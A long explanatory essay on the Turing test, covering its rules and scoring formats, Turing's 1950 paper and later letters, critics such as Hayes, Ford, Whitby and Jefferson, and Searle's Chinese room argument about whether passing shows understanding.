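# The Turing test and the either-or comparison of human and machine intelligence

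## What the Turing test is, and four ways it can be either-or

The Turing test is a method for deciding whether a machine is intelligent. People hold typed conversations with the machine, and if they cannot reliably tell it from a human, it counts as intelligent. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he replaced the question "Can machines think?" with what he called the imitation game. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about it ever since. Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, can now pass it, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. One long-running complaint is that the test taught people to compare human and machine intelligence in an either-or way, with nothing between human and machine or between intelligent and unintelligent.

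### The rules and the two formats

An interrogator sits alone in a room and questions a person and a machine, who are elsewhere and known to the interrogator only as X and Y. The interrogator can ask about any subject. Questions and answers are typed, so the interrogator can't see or hear X and Y. In 1950 this meant using a teleprinter, a typewriter wired to another typewriter. The machine tries to make the interrogator take it for the human, and it may lie. For example, the philosopher Jack Copeland writes in his introduction to Turing's paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004) that the machine can answer "No" when asked whether it is a computer, and can respond to a large multiplication with a long pause and a plausible wrong answer. The person tries to help the interrogator, but typing "I'm the human, don't listen to the other one" does little good, because the machine can type the same.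 At the end the interrogator decides either that X is the person and Y is the machine, or that Y is the person and X is the machine.

Many experimenters replace this three-party test with a simpler two-party test, in which the interrogator questions one hidden partner, a person in some rounds and a machine in others, and must say which it was. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) calls the three-party format "parallel-paired" and the two-party format "viva voce". Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, ran the two-party version with five-minute chats in a mock messaging app. They prefer it because it is easier to run and because the machine's result does not depend on how human a second player seems.

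This change alters what the score means. In the three-party test, the interrogator must label one player human and the other a machine, so an interrogator who cannot tell them apart will pick the machine as the human in about half the rounds. In the two-party test, a suspicious interrogator can call everybody a machine. Jones and Bergen's interrogators judged real people to be human only 67 per cent of the time. An interrogator who could not tell machines from people would call both human at the same rate, but that rate need not be 50 per cent.

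*What is the Turing Test?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), gives the usual criterion: the machine passes if the evaluator cannot reliably tell it from a human. Measuring reliability takes many rounds, since anyone can guess right once, and a threshold. Some readers set the threshold at a 30 per cent error rate, based on Turing's prediction that by the end of the twentieth century an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. Jones and Bergen find this threshold arbitrary and doubt that Turing meant it as a definition of success. They prefer 50 per cent, the point at which interrogators do no better than chance. Copeland takes a different benchmark from Turing's paper, which first describes the game with a man pretending to be a woman. On Copeland's reading, the machine does well if interrogators are wrong about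 it as often as they are wrong about the man.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that the test's percentages, minutes and number of rounds can all be adjusted, even though Turing's prediction fixed some of them. The choice of judges also matters. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) mentions at least one human who failed the test.

### Four features that pass for one

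People who call the test binary tend to have several complaints in mind at once. Four features are worth pulling apart.

The forced choice is the rule that the interrogator must answer "human" or "machine", with nothing in between. This rule is easy to relax. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests letting interrogators give probabilities, such as 75 per cent that A is the machine, and Jones and Bergen collected a confidence rating with every verdict. But such a number still expresses the interrogator's confidence about a yes-or-no question, not the degree to which A is a machine.

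In their 1995 attack on the Turing test, *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, the computer scientists Hayes and Ford conclude that half of humanity would fail, because the forced choice requires one player to be labelled "machine". The Stanford Encyclopedia replies convincingly that the interrogator is deciding which seat holds the machine, and a mistake about that is no evidence that the person lacks intelligence.

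The pass mark is the score above which a machine is said to have passed, so it turns a percentage into a yes or no. An exam with a pass mark of 40 fails both the student with 39 and the student with 5. In Jones and Bergen's study, interrogators judged GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to be human in 54 per cent of its conversations. Whether GPT-4 passed depends on the pass mark. It passes if the mark is 30 per cent. It also passes at 50 per cent, on Jones and Bergen's definition, because its score does not differ significantly from chance. It fails if the mark is 67 per cent, the score that real people reached, and the gap is too large to attribute to luck.

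Some critics think the problem is more basic than where the pass mark is set. Whitby (1997), in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, objects that the test, read as a definition of intelligence, is "all or nothing" and gives no idea of what a partial success would look like. Hayes and Ford say that it can test only for complete success, because a man who failed to seem feminine in a tenth of what he said would almost always lose. If each answer independently has a one-in-ten chance of giving the man away, he survives a game of $N$ answers with probability $0.9^N$, which is 59 per cent for five answers and 12 per cent for twenty. An impostor who slips only once in a hundred answers survives twenty of them 82 per cent of the time. The share of rounds won therefore rises as the imitation improves, and a researcher who reports that share has a measure of partial progress. But the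 complaint is still partly right, because the share is a single number, and a machine that has become better at jokes could show the same gain as one that has become better at logic.

The human yardstick is the use of human behaviour or performance as the only standard of intelligence. Judging machines only by how closely they match humans leaves no way to rate one as better than human. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, gives the example of a chess program that interrogators could spot because it played too well, so it might gain by making deliberate mistakes. Hayes and Ford argue that the yardstick also overlooks abilities below the human level. A dog would never win an imitation game, yet dogs plainly exhibit cognition, and a machine with a dog's abilities would be interesting to build.

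Whether the Turing test uses this yardstick depends on what one concludes when a machine fails. Copeland holds that success in the game is arguably sufficient for thinking but certainly not necessary, just as anyone who breathes spontaneously is alive but someone may be alive without doing so. On that reading, failure shows nothing either way about whether a machine thinks, and likeness to people is one sign of intelligence among others. This answers the objection that the test denies intelligence to dogs. It is less effective against Hayes and Ford's other worry, about what researchers try to build, because a goal can steer a field towards imitation even if everybody agrees that imitation is optional.

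Substitution is the assumption that a machine's success means taking a human's place. A café owner makes this assumption if they count a new coffee machine as a success only once it has replaced a barista. The rules of the game contain a hint of substitution, since the machine takes over a part that a person had been playing, but taking a part in a parlour game is very different from taking a job. The critics who emphasize substitution are concerned with the purposes of AI research. Hayes and Ford want machines that amplify people's thinking, as hydraulic power amplifies their muscles, and Whitby would prefer something like a workbench, which helps a person get more done.

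These four ways of being either-or do not always occur together. Suppose a three-party test has 200 rounds and a pass mark of 50 per cent. If the testers dropped the pass mark and published only the result, say that the interrogator picked the machine as the human in 68 rounds, there would be no yes-or-no verdict. The human yardstick would remain, because the 34 per cent would still measure only the machine's likeness to people. The testers could instead keep the pass mark and drop the forced choice. Interrogators would then give probabilities, and the machine would pass if they put its chance of being the human at 50 per cent or more on average. A smoke alarm has to meet a pass mark but has no human yardstick, since it doesn't need to detect smoke the way people do. Automatic lifts replaced lift attendants without imitating them, so substitution doesn't require a human yardstick either.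 A psychologist who builds a program to make the same mistakes as people, in order to study those mistakes, uses a human yardstick but replaces no one.

This sorting is meant to show, for each case, which feature an argument applies to and whether a proposed repair changes that feature or a different one. Turing did not make these four distinctions, and neither did Hayes and Ford or Whitby, whose arguments often rely on two or three of the features together.

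### Graded and complementary accounts

Two alternatives to the either-or view come up again and again, and they too are easy to run together.

A graded account holds that abilities differ in degree, as when one translator is better than another, and also in kind. Differences in kind matter as much, because with only a single scale from stupid to clever, people would still argue about who ranks above whom. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Brynjolfsson (2022) avoids the phrase "human-level AI" because it suggests that intelligence lies on one dimension, perhaps with people at the top. A pocket calculator from the 1970s beats the cleverest human at multiplication, and a chimpanzee beats them at short-term memory, but both are hopeless at many things that people find easy. On a graded account, the sensible answer to "Is it intelligent?" is an ability profile, which gives a separate score for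 each ability.

Graded evidence for intelligence does not imply that intelligence itself is graded. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that Turing's test was probabilistic from the start, since longer games, more games and more skilled players all justify more confidence that a successful machine is intelligent. Someone can hold this view and still think that a machine either has intelligence or lacks it, just as a doctor can be 80 per cent sure that a patient is pregnant.

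A complementary account holds that people and machines are good at different things and may do best together. The first does not guarantee the second, because two workers with different strengths can still get in each other's way. Complementarity in the strict sense means that the pair does better than either partner alone, and whether it does has to be measured. Brynjolfsson adds that complementarity matters politically, because where people and machines are complements, people remain indispensable and keep their bargaining power.

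A person can hold the graded account without the complementary one, or the reverse. Someone may believe that intelligence is a bundle of many abilities, each a matter of degree, and also expect machines to overtake people on every one of them until a human partner adds only delay. Someone else may be certain that no machine thinks at all and still observe that an accountant with a spreadsheet does better work than either does alone. The two accounts also offer alternatives to different features of the test. The graded account replaces the pass mark with degrees and the human yardstick with kinds of intelligence, while the complementary account replaces substitution with complementarity.

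Critics and defenders of the test both argue from Turing's 1950 paper, but critics say the test fixed an either-or view of intelligence, while defenders say later readers did. Hayes and Ford blame Turing. They read the imitation game as a definite research goal that he set, one that excludes any intelligence weaker than, stronger than or different from the human sort, and they want the field to abandon it. Whitby shares much of their diagnosis but mostly blames readers who mistook the game for a definition. In the fullest recent defence, *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, Gonçalves (2025) addresses six common criticisms and traces them largely to Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the 1966 chatbot ELIZA. Gonçalves argues that Turing was offering a thought experiment to answer sceptics of his day. In his account, Weizenbaum shifted the question from whether a machine could learn to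 converse to how easily a simple program could fool people, and the chatbot contests of the 1990s continued that version.

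## Turing's 1950 paper: how the comparison was set up

The imitation game takes up little more than three of the twenty-eight pages that Turing published in the philosophy journal *Mind* in October 1950. Six pages on digital computers follow, and then about eighteen in which he answers objections and suggests how to build machines that learn. Several sentences that bear on the either-or question come after the rules of the game, and others are in letters and radio talks from the next two years.

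Turing refuses to answer "Can machines think?" by studying how people use the words, because that would reduce the question to a Gallup poll. Ordinary usage would also have favoured the answer "no". *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) quotes the Oxford English Dictionary of the day, which contrasted a machine with "a being having life, consciousness and will". By that definition a thinking machine is a contradiction in terms, and the philosopher Wolfe Mays, who had debated Turing in Manchester, quoted the entry against him. English therefore already had an either-or distinction between machines and thinking things before Turing devised his game.

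### A man, a woman and a machine

Turing first describes the game with three people and no machine. Player A is a man, player B is a woman, and the interrogator, who may be of either sex, has to work out which is which from typed answers. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and, if asked about his hair, might say it is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help, and Turing thinks her best strategy is probably to tell the truth.

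Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. The standard for the machine therefore depends on how often the men succeed. If men posing as women fool interrogators in 40 rounds out of 100, the machine needs to fool them in about 40, but if the men manage only 15, it needs only about 15. Turing gives no figure for the men, so this standard doesn't set a specific success rate for the machine.

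Taken literally, the question now requires the machine to pass for a woman, since it has taken over the man's task. But eight pages later, Turing restates the question with a computer as A and "the part of B being taken by a man". Susan Sterrett and some other commentators hold that he wanted the machine to impersonate a woman. Copeland finds this unlikely, because in 1951 Turing asked whether a computer could imitate a brain, and in 1952 he described a machine that must pretend to be a man. Abramson (2011), in *Descartes' influence on Turing*, agrees with Copeland. The 1950 paper also supports their view, because when Turing discusses how arithmetic might give the machine away, the interrogator is trying to tell "the machine from the man".

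The choice of reading changes what the interrogator has to decide. Some readers think that in the gender version the interrogator would still be asking which player was the woman. The question "human or machine?" would then never come up during play, and the machine's success would appear only in the statistics. In the ordinary version the interrogator faces exactly that question. (The literary scholar Katherine Hayles later took the gender game in another direction, as a lesson about minds and bodies.)

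Turing also has two machines play each other. Any machine that moves between a limited number of separate states can be described by a table listing which state follows from each state and input. A digital computer with enough storage and speed can work through that table and give the same outputs, so an interrogator could not tell the two apart. A computer can even imitate a machine that works with continuous quantities and gives slightly inexact answers. Asked for the value of π, it could choose 3.14 with a probability of 55 per cent and nearby values the rest of the time. Turing therefore thinks he loses little by admitting only digital computers to the game. He adds that, strictly speaking, no machine jumps between separate states. He calls it a "convenient fiction" to treat a light switch as always definitely on or off, but does not say the same about the interrogator's two possible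 verdicts.

### Thinking that does not look human

The typed answers hide the players' bodies, which Turing counts as an advantage because he does not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. His sample dialogue shows how a machine might play. It declines to write a sonnet, solves a small chess problem, and takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764, giving an answer of 105,621, which is 100 too low.

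He then raises an objection to his own game. A man who pretended to be a computer would lose at once, because his arithmetic would be slow and inaccurate, but nobody would conclude that he couldn't think. So a machine might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but hardly resembles human thought. Turing calls this objection "a very strong one", but replies only that if a machine can play the game satisfactorily, "we need not be troubled by this objection".

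The reply works only because Turing, as Copeland points out, treats success in the game as sufficient for thinking but not necessary. A thinker that loses the game, as the objection describes, would refute the claim that every thinker can win, but Turing never makes that claim.

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a machine with moral scruples about lying. However intelligent the machine was, it would fail the test as soon as the interrogator asked whether it was a machine.

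Turing's reply is logically complete, but it only helps with machines that pass. If every machine anyone built remained easy to spot, and some of them thought in their own way, we could learn nothing about any of them from the game. Turing believed that digital computers would do well, so he could set the objection aside. But a researcher who used no other test could work for years beside a machine that thought in an alien way without finding out, so this strong objection deserved more than the one clause Turing gave it.

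### What 70 per cent means

Turing begins his discussion of objections with the prediction that some readers treat as a pass mark: in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. Each round ends in a right or a wrong identification, so

$$P(\text{wrong}) = 1 - P(\text{right}) \geq 1 - 0.70 = 0.30.$$

A wrong identification means the interrogator has picked the machine as the human. Turing therefore predicted that the machine would win at least 30 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, so his prediction allowed for interrogators doing up to 20 percentage points better than chance.

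Turing introduces the figure with "I believe", and nowhere says that a machine which reaches it has passed. The standard he did state is the interrogator's error rate when a man is player A, which could easily differ from 30 per cent. If men fooled the interrogator in 45 per cent of rounds, a machine that did so in 30 per cent would fulfil the prediction but fall short of the standard. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, suggests that Turing chose 70 rather than 50 per cent because the task already seemed hard enough. That may be right, but Turing gives no reason.

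He says more about the storage and the fifty years. The prediction assumes a storage capacity of about $10^9$ binary digits, roughly 6,000 times that of the computer then running at Manchester. Turing reckoned that he wrote about a thousand digits of programme a day. Sixty people working for fifty years at that rate would write

$$60 \times 50 \times 365 \times 1{,}000 \approx 1.1 \times 10^9$$

digits, enough to fill the store, provided that nothing went into the waste-paper basket. He wanted a quicker method, and proposed writing a simple programme like a child's mind and then educating it.

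Turing's second prediction is that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Gonçalves reads this as the first prediction restated in common language, so that the 30 per cent stands for life in a culture that has got used to thinking machines. The two predictions surely belong together. But Turing calls the question about the game the "more accurate form" of the original, and he would hardly have needed to specify the machine's storage if he only wanted an image of cultural change.

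Scholars also disagree about the word "average". Copeland takes an average interrogator to be someone without special expertise, such as someone who is neither a computer scientist nor a psychologist. Kabbach thinks the phrase refers mainly to a statistical abstraction, the combined judgement of many interrogators, and points out that Turing wrote "an average interrogator" in the singular. The two readings differ if, for example, half the interrogators are right 90 per cent of the time and the other half 50 per cent. The pool then averages 70 per cent, although no single interrogator has a 70 per cent chance of being right.

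The singular is weak evidence, since "an average reader" ordinarily means a typical reader. Kabbach has better evidence elsewhere in Turing's paper, where Turing imagines using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics. The two readings are compatible, as Kabbach accepts, and together they describe a pool of ordinary people whose individual quirks partly cancel out. Each person still answers yes or no, and the result becomes a matter of degree only when someone adds up the answers.

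Kabbach reads Turing as wanting the machine to be average too. In 1943 Turing reportedly told colleagues at Bell Laboratories that he was after "just a *mediocre* brain", and a machine playing his game has to make the mistakes ordinary people make. Kabbach infers that models such as ChatGPT are unlikely to pass consistently, because their makers aim for exceptional performance. Later results have gone against that forecast, but they don't undermine his reading of what Turing wanted.

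### Jefferson's objection from consciousness

Of the nine objections that Turing answers, the argument from consciousness has lasted the longest. He takes it from *The mind of mechanical man*, a widely circulated lecture by the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson (1949). Jefferson would not agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine could write a sonnet or a concerto because of emotions it had felt, and could know that it had written it. The machine would also have to feel pleasure at its successes and grief when its valves fused, not merely signal them.

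Turing replies that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same reasoning would leave each of us unsure whether anyone else thinks. He says people avoid that conclusion by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagines an oral examination in which a machine defends a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan just as well. The machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas. If a machine could keep this up, Turing doubts that Jefferson would still call it "an easy contrivance".

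Turing is arguing for consistency here, not trying to prove that the machine feels anything. He grants that consciousness is mysterious, and denies only that we must solve the mystery before we can answer his question. His argument is weakest in its comparison with other people, because we have more to go on in their case than what they say. They also have bodies and brains like ours. Jefferson could have replied in those terms, because he held that the brain "remains itself" and is unique in nature however well machines mimic its functions. John Searle later used a thought experiment to attack the same inference from good answers to understanding.

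Turing's argument is strong against Jefferson himself, though. Abramson points out that elsewhere in the same lecture, Jefferson endorses the idea that language can distinguish machines from humans. Someone who expects machines to fail a test of conversation and treats that failure as decisive can't easily add a requirement about feelings once a machine looks likely to pass.

The polite convention is to assume that everyone thinks, and Turing argues that we should assume the same of a machine that talks as well as people do. The convention doesn't distinguish between degrees of thinking or between different ways of thinking.

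### Chess, Descartes and the choice of conversation

The first version of the game used chess instead of conversation. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report, Turing describes a "paper machine", a set of rules for playing chess that a person carries out with pencil and paper. A rather poor player sits in one room and plays against either another poor player or the paper machine in a second room, with the moves sent between them. Turing writes that the first player may find it quite difficult to tell which opponent he has, and adds that he has tried such an experiment himself.

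The report ends with a section on intelligence as an "emotional concept". Turing writes there that whether we call something intelligent depends no less on "our own state of mind and training" than on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, we are less tempted to imagine intelligence. One person may therefore call a machine intelligent while another, who has watched the same moves but worked out its rules, does not. Gonçalves uses the remark to explain why Turing later wanted interrogators who were not experts on machines, since experts would tend to explain the intelligence away.

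In 1948 Turing already thought that learning a language would be the most impressive achievement for a machine, and the most human. He set it aside because it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and movement. Gonçalves argues that his critics changed his mind during 1949. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess because a machine can play any game whose rules one can spell out. Jefferson argued that speech sets people apart from other animals, and quoted René Descartes in support.

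Descartes had claimed in his *Discourse on the Method* (1637) that there are two very certain ways to tell a person from a machine built to look and act like one. First, a machine might utter words, and even cry out when touched in a particular spot, but it could never arrange words to reply sensibly to whatever anyone said in its presence, as even the dullest people can. Second, it might do some things as well as people or better, but it would fail at others, which would show that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from understanding. For Descartes, reason is a "universal instrument" that works in every kind of situation, while a machine needs a separate mechanism for each.

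Abramson went to the archive at King's College, Cambridge, to find out whether Turing knew this argument. Turing's copy of Jefferson's lecture has two pencil marks in the margin, which the archive's notes identify as Turing's. One is beside the passage on sonnets and emotions that Turing quoted in his 1950 paper. The other is beside Jefferson's summary of Descartes, and it was pressed so hard that the dent goes through five pages.

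Turing had therefore very likely read about the language test before he wrote his paper. It is harder to establish that he got his own test from it. Abramson leaves open how much Descartes contributed, from helping to crystallise Turing's idea to supplying all of it. The chess experiment is evidence against Descartes having supplied all of it, because by 1948 Turing already had the blind comparison with a hidden opponent. He could still have taken the idea of comparing conversation from Descartes, by way of Jefferson.

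Descartes wanted to mark a boundary between machines and people. He thought it practically impossible for a machine to hold a conversation, so failure would show that something was a machine. Turing kept this test but expected machines to pass it. He also dropped the inference from failure, and with it Descartes's second test, which treats uneven abilities as proof that a machine understands nothing. Without that second test, a calculator that multiplies brilliantly and does nothing else would be a machine with one ability.

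### Letters, lectures and broadcasts, 1951 and 1952

Turing's plainest statement on the either-or question is in a letter of about June 1951 to the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley, which Gonçalves publishes. He expected that "any attempt to draw any sharp line" between what machines and brains can do would fail. He thought the difference was "largely a quantitative matter" of storage, though people might never find the right programme. He added that such a machine would be "another species of the thinking genus" rather than a man.

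The letter complicates Kabbach's claim that Turing treated intelligence in the old sense, as a faculty that one either has or lacks, and not in the sense made familiar by the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, in which people have more or less of it. The question "Can machines think?" seems to fit the old sense, but the biological metaphor allows for both. An animal either belongs to a genus or does not, and the species within that genus can still differ a great deal.

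The 1950 paper has another picture of how degrees can add up to a sharp difference. Turing compares a mind to an atomic pile, the reactor of his day, in which each incoming neutron may set others loose. Suppose that every idea prompts $r$ further ideas on average. As long as $r$ is below 1, a single idea leads to

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

ideas in total: two if $r$ is 0.5, and ten if it is 0.9. At 1 or above, the expected total has no limit. Turing suggests that most human minds are below this critical point and a small proportion above it, and that animals' minds are well below. He asks whether a machine could get above it. The quantity $r$ varies smoothly, but what happens on either side of 1 is very different, so someone can believe in degrees of intelligence and in a real threshold at the same time.

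In a BBC talk in May 1951, Turing argued that it was not altogether unreasonable to call digital computers brains. He also hoped that nobody would put great effort into giving machines human features unrelated to intellect, such as the shape of the body. He thought the results would be unpleasant in the way artificial flowers are.

At about the same time, Turing told a Manchester society that good performance is not always adequate proof. He said that a sufficiently elaborate machine could do well in any range of tests, but would give itself away by repeating the same sort of mistake and being unable to correct itself (quoted in Gonçalves, 2024, *Passed the Turing Test*). He would be much more impressed by a machine that learned from experience. Even then, a teacher could choose the experiences to produce a structure planned in advance, which Turing thought would be flagrant cheating, "almost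 on a par with having a man inside the machine".

Turing had changed the game again by January 1952, when he discussed it on the BBC with Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. He said he did not want to define thinking, and proposed a jury of people who were not experts on machines. Each jury would judge many times and would sometimes question a real man, so that its members could not simply answer "It must be a machine" every time. This is the two-party test with a precaution against suspicious interrogators, who are still a problem for it. The machine could use tricks such as pausing before an answer or making spelling mistakes, and it would pass if it fooled "a considerable proportion" of the jury. This was the closest Turing came to setting a pass mark, but he did not specify the proportion.

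### Definition, criterion, evidence or thought experiment

In 1956 the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Claude Shannon referred to "the Turing definition of thinking", and many later writers have agreed that Turing was offering a definition. Copeland disagrees, mainly because Turing discussed the objection that a machine might think in a way very different from a man's and so lose the game. If thinking simply meant success in the game, no thinker could always lose, and Turing would have had to call this objection confused, but he called it strong. He also called the game a "criterion", and his 1952 statement that he did not want to define thinking settles the matter.

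A criterion for thinking may guarantee that a machine thinks or only provide evidence that it does. If passing the test guaranteed thinking in every conceivable case, a machine with a man hidden inside it would count as a thinking machine. Turing regarded that as cheating, so he must have cared about how the performance was produced. Abramson therefore sides with the philosopher James Moor, who in 1976 described success in the test as inductive evidence of thinking. A fever that responds to an antibiotic is good evidence of a bacterial infection, but a laboratory result could overturn the diagnosis. Similarly, opening the machine and finding a man inside could overturn the conclusion that the machine thinks.

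Abramson argues that Turing also had a requirement about the machine's inner workings. Under this requirement, a thinking machine's behaviour must be unpredictable even to someone who can read its programme. On this interpretation, Turing was betting that any machine that could win the game would also meet the requirement. Ned Block later challenged that bet by imagining a machine that wins with stored answers.

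The inductive reading fits the texts best. It explains why Turing could ask for many rounds and many interrogators, why he worried about cheating, and why failing the test isn't evidence against a machine's intelligence. It also takes "sufficient" to mean enough for practical confidence rather than logical proof.

Gonçalves's reading is about the purpose of the game, so it conflicts with these less directly than it may seem to. He counts four line-ups in the 1950 paper: man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, and machine and man. Hayes and Ford thought the variation was poor experimental design. Gonçalves compares it to what the physicist Ernst Mach called the basic method of thought experiments, in which one varies the conditions step by step and checks whether the result still holds. Mach's example is a falling stone. However high above the ground we imagine it, we would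 not expect it to stop being drawn to the earth, so even the moon must be subject to the same pull. In Gonçalves's view, Turing changes the players one at a time to suggest that imitation has no natural stopping point.

On this reading, the details of the game are concessions to Turing's opponents. Turing replaced chess with conversation because chess would not impress Polanyi and Jefferson. He used the gender game to answer Jefferson's claim that sex hormones cause peculiarities of behaviour that a machine could not reproduce. The second player, B, also comes from Jefferson, who had mocked the mechanical tortoises built by the neurophysiologist Grey Walter and remarked that a real tortoise would find one "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". Jefferson was setting a real member of the species beside an artificial one to expose the artificial one. Gonçalves notes that player B appears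 in Turing's test of 1950 but not in the versions of 1948, 1951 and 1952.

This explains much that is otherwise odd about the paper, but the link with the tortoise remains circumstantial, since Turing never connects the gender game with Jefferson. The claim that Turing did not mean anyone to carry out the test is even harder to accept. He wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his prediction would come from waiting until the end of the century "and then doing the experiment described". Gonçalves takes this as a call to build learning machines, and sees propaganda in it, because Turing has just mentioned "recitations tending to produce belief". But that phrase refers to two analogies in the preceding paragraphs, one of them the atomic pile, which Turing is contrasting with the experiment. He had also tried the chess version, and in 1952 he was working out rules for juries. Mach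 himself observed that a thought experiment can come before a real one.

Gonçalves also holds that a machine prepared specially for the test does not qualify, so nobody has yet run a genuine test. He is objecting to scripted chatbots, beginning with Joseph Weizenbaum's. Turing did hope that a machine would pick up human fallibility naturally, by learning. But earlier in the same paper, he describes a machine "programmed for playing the game" that deliberately makes arithmetic mistakes to confuse the interrogator. He noticed the tension and told the reader to reconcile the two passages. Together with the spelling mistakes of 1952, this suggests that he disliked tricks as proof of intelligence but never made a rule against them.

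If Gonçalves is right about the concessions, the use of human performance as the standard came largely from Turing's critics. Jefferson and Descartes had said that machines could not do what people do with language, and Turing agreed to argue by that standard. Later researchers who took the game as a goal kept the standard but forgot the argument it came from.

### The either-or features in the text

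The interrogator faces a forced choice from the first page, where he must say which player is which. In Turing's 1952 version, juries must say whether they have been questioning a man or a machine. Turing never suggests an answer in between, although his statistics turn many either-or answers into a proportion.

Turing's paper sets no numerical pass mark. Turing makes a comparison with the man's error rate, for which he gives no figure, and a prediction of 70 per cent, which later readers turned into a threshold.

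A machine can succeed in Turing's game only by resembling a person, and Turing assumes that its best strategy is to answer as a man would. But he accepts that there may be very different kinds of thinking. In discussing the limits of machines, he also remarks that there might be men cleverer than any given machine, and then other machines cleverer again. He offers no way to measure either cleverness or these other kinds of thinking. Hayes and Ford are therefore right that the game rewards resemblance to people, but wrong to suppose that Turing thought nothing else could count as intelligence.

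Turing only hints at machines replacing people. The machine takes a man's part in the game, and at the end of the paper Turing hopes that machines "will eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". In a 1947 lecture he had warned that the "masters" of computing, as well as its "servants", were liable to be replaced. But he did not require a machine to replace anyone at work in order to succeed. He also did not consider what a person and a machine might do together; in his game, the two people are on the same side against the machine.

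## Three thought experiments about what passing or failing would show

Philosophers kept asking whether machines can think even after Turing proposed replacing that question with his game. Moor (1976), in *An analysis of the turing test*, gave a good reason to keep asking it. If the question is too meaningless to discuss, nobody can judge whether the game is a suitable replacement. A computer that learns to play one more game is of little interest unless its success shows something about thinking.

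Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, quotes Moor on this point and writes out the reasoning that leads from a pass to a mind. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. If a machine passes a Turing test, it gives sensible replies to what people say to it.
2. If a machine gives sensible replies to what people say to it, it is intelligent.
3. Therefore, if a machine passes a Turing test, it is intelligent.

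The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block reject step 2. Each describes a system that gives sensible replies although nothing inside it understands or works out what they mean. The cognitive scientist Robert French accepts the conclusion but objects that an intelligent machine could easily fail the test. This doesn't contradict Turing, who claimed only that passing is sufficient.

### Searle's Chinese room

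In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used the example of a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a reader will say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could do the same because it stored general information about restaurants. Searle accepted psychologists' use of such programs as tools, which he called weak AI. He objected to strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands the story and that its program explains how people understand it.

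Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Without his knowledge, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, the rules a program, and the symbols he hands back answers. Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and to the people outside these answers look as good as the Chinese ones, although he understands only the English.

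The argument has three steps:

1. The man in the room does everything that a computer does when it runs the program.
2. The man does not understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

The same would be true of any other program, Searle adds, because a person could follow its rules too without understanding anything.

Hardly anyone thinks that the man understands Chinese, so the dispute is over whether something else does. According to the systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, the man is only part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. Everything in the system would then be in him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Searle concludes that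 the system would not understand it either.

That last step is weaker than it looks, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. For example, a woman's heart may weigh 300 grams, though she weighs much more. The man's ignorance therefore doesn't show whether a system of memorised rules running inside him understands Chinese. Searle considers the idea that the man contains two subsystems, one for each language. He replies that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". But this describes what the man knows about the symbols, and a defender of the systems reply will say that the subsystem knows more than he does.

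Searle makes a stronger point when he asks why anyone should believe this second understander exists. The only reason he can find is that its answers would pass the Turing test, and his dispute with his critics is about whether passing is enough. Neither side can therefore use the room to refute the other, because Searle has not proved that the system lacks understanding and his critics have given him no independent reason to think it has any.

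The robot reply, from Yale, is that a computer would understand what its symbols are about if it were put inside a robot with a camera and moving limbs. Searle first notes that this concedes part of his case, since it makes understanding depend on more than symbols and rules. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this and only follows the rules. He gives a similar answer to people who want the program to simulate every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. A man could reproduce the pattern of nerve activity by opening and closing valves in a huge network of water pipes, without understanding Chinese. Both answers again rely on the ignorance of the man inside, so anyone who accepted the systems reply has no reason to give it up here.

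At Yale, Searle also heard Turing's argument that we judge other people's minds by their behaviour too. He replied that he was asking what we attribute to others when we say they have minds, not how we know that they have them. This separates two questions that Turing had treated as one. Passing the test might be our best evidence of understanding even if understanding is quite different from passing.

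When critics told Searle that understanding comes in degrees, he answered "of course, of course". He understood stories well in English, less well in French, still less in German and not at all in Chinese. But he held that a computer's understanding, like that of his car or adding machine, "is zero", and that no program could give anything even a small degree of understanding.

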